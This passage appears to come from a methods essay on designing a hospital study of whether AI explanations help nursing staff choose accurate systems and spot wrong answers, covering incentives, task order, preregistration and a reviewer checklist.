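Evidence is mixed on whether paying people makes them more careful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked obscure questions about films and offered AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In an experiment with 812 people, they paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. Among participants who could consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on fewer of the six questions (4.9 on average, compared with 5.4), and more of their answers were right (17%, compared with 10%). But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), bonuses for accuracy did not significantly raise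 accuracy or appear to reduce over-reliance.

Participants can at least learn from the payment rules what the researchers want, provided they understand the rules. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that crowd workers made with AI. Only five discussed how the researchers had explained the payment, and only 12 discussed its possible effects. The hospital should give participants a short quiz on the payment rules and repeat the rules before each block of questions.

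### The order of tasks

The order matters because answering one question can change how people answer the next. Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every answer in their 812-person experiment. Among people with no AI and no money at stake, 17% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 36% and 44% in two earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing, so they dropped them, and "I don't know" responses rose to 32% in the next experiment. The experiments used different groups of people, so the comparison is not a proper test, but it is a good reason to keep ratings away from the main outcome.

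Asking for a rating after each judgement doesn't solve the problem, because it still comes before the next judgement. The hospital therefore uses this order:

1. Participants describe their job and experience and rate their own knowledge of medicines.
2. They read the instructions, which make no claims about how good the systems are, and take the quiz.
3. They judge two pairs on same-answer questions.
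4. They judge two other pairs on random questions.
5. For the last pair only, they estimate how many of the next 100 questions each system would answer correctly. They then fill in a trust questionnaire and finally a satisfaction questionnaire.
6. A few days later, they judge the 30 single answers, which come from a randomly assigned system they have not seen.

Participants get no feedback until the end of the second session. The same-answer questions come first, before anyone has learned to look for disagreements. The hospital assigns the systems in the last step because people who recognise the better system may also be better at spotting errors. If participants used the systems they had chosen, the hospital could not separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the system.

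The trust questions should be about the system, not about changes in trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the item "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions", but a nurse who has only used the system with explanations can't know how much she would have trusted it without them.

### Change over repeated use

Two sessions can't show what happens after months of use on a ward. Vereschak and colleagues report that an early mistake can have a lasting effect on trust, and that one near the end can distort people's ratings because they remember it best. The hospital should vary where the wrong answers fall, so that one system's errors don't happen to come last.

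The hospital can also ask some participants to repeat the second session every week for a month, with the same system and new questions. These sessions remain simulations because it would be wrong to let nurses use a system with known serious faults on real patients. Each week, participants learn which of the previous week's answers were wrong. Staff often discover mistakes late, but Vereschak and colleagues found very few studies with delayed feedback. The hospital can then see whether participants learn to recognise the system's errors or only become more cautious.

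### Registering the main outcome

The study produces many numbers, and some may look impressive by chance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for instance, has hypotheses about understanding, trust, performance, reliance and appropriate reliance. If explanations had no effect on five such outcomes, five independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

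Before recruiting anyone, the hospital therefore registers one main outcome, the share of correct choices on same-answer questions with real explanations compared with placebos, and treats every other measure as secondary. It also registers the rules for excluding people, the number of participants set by simulation, and a statistical model that treats participants, questions and pairs as samples.

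The hospital should also register what it will do with the result. For example, it could agree to rely on staff trials only if a labelled test would add less than 3 points at a gap of 20. That requires a p above 0.85, so 0.65 would not be enough even if it were clearly better than guessing.

Registration also makes it harder to overlook a failed prediction. Marcoccia and colleagues registered the prediction that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", and reported that three experiments did not support it.

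### Reading the results together

In the table, natural pairs are those in which the more accurate system also has the more polished explanations.

| Result | Likely reading | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choose the right system but use many of its wrong answers | The explanations reveal general quality but not individual errors | Use staff trials for buying, and have pharmacists check risky answers |
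| Staff spot wrong answers but show no preference between systems | The explanations help people check an answer but not predict accuracy on other questions | Show explanations on the wards, but buy on the basis of a labelled test |
| Trust rises for both systems | The explanations persuade, unless staff had trusted both systems too little | Compare estimated with measured accuracy, and check whether staff use more wrong answers |
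| Satisfaction is high but choices are at chance | Staff like the explanations but can't judge competence from them | Treat satisfaction as a sign of whether staff will read them |
| Staff succeed only on natural pairs | They are choosing the better presentation | Do not rely on staff trials, since the next vendor may write well and answer badly |
| Staff succeed only on random questions, with or without explanations | They are judging the answers | Run trials with answers only, and include many questions on which the systems disagree |

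A result at chance may also mean that the study was too small or that participants did not read the explanations, so the hospital should check both before concluding that explanations don't help.

### A checklist for reviewers

Vereschak and colleagues propose 16 guidelines for studies of trust in AI. The questions below combine several of them with the requirements of this design. A reviewer should be able to answer each question from the published paper.

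- Do the researchers state the decision that the results should inform, and define trust, reliance and satisfaction separately?
- Did they measure each system's accuracy on the kind of question participants saw, and do they give a margin of error?
- Did they use several pairs of systems, including some in which the weaker system has the more attractive explanations?
- Do they say how they chose the questions, how often the systems agreed and how many answers were wrong?
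- Did control groups see the same systems and questions with no explanations and with placebos?
- Do the participants resemble the intended users, and did the researchers record their expertise and confidence in their own knowledge?
- Did participants know their options, the payment rule and roughly how often the answers were right, without learning which system was better?
- Did the researchers pay and score participants by the same rule, and check that they understood it?
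- Did participants make their choices before rating trust or satisfaction, and do the researchers publish the full order and wording?
- Did they register one main outcome, its analysis and their exclusion rules before collecting data, and do they label later analyses as exploratory?
- Does the analysis allow for differences between participants, questions and pairs?
- Do they report how often people accepted right and wrong answers separately, with the counts?
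- Did they use an established trust questionnaire, explain any changes and report how reliable it was in their own sample?
- Do they say how long participants used the systems, and limit their conclusions to that period?
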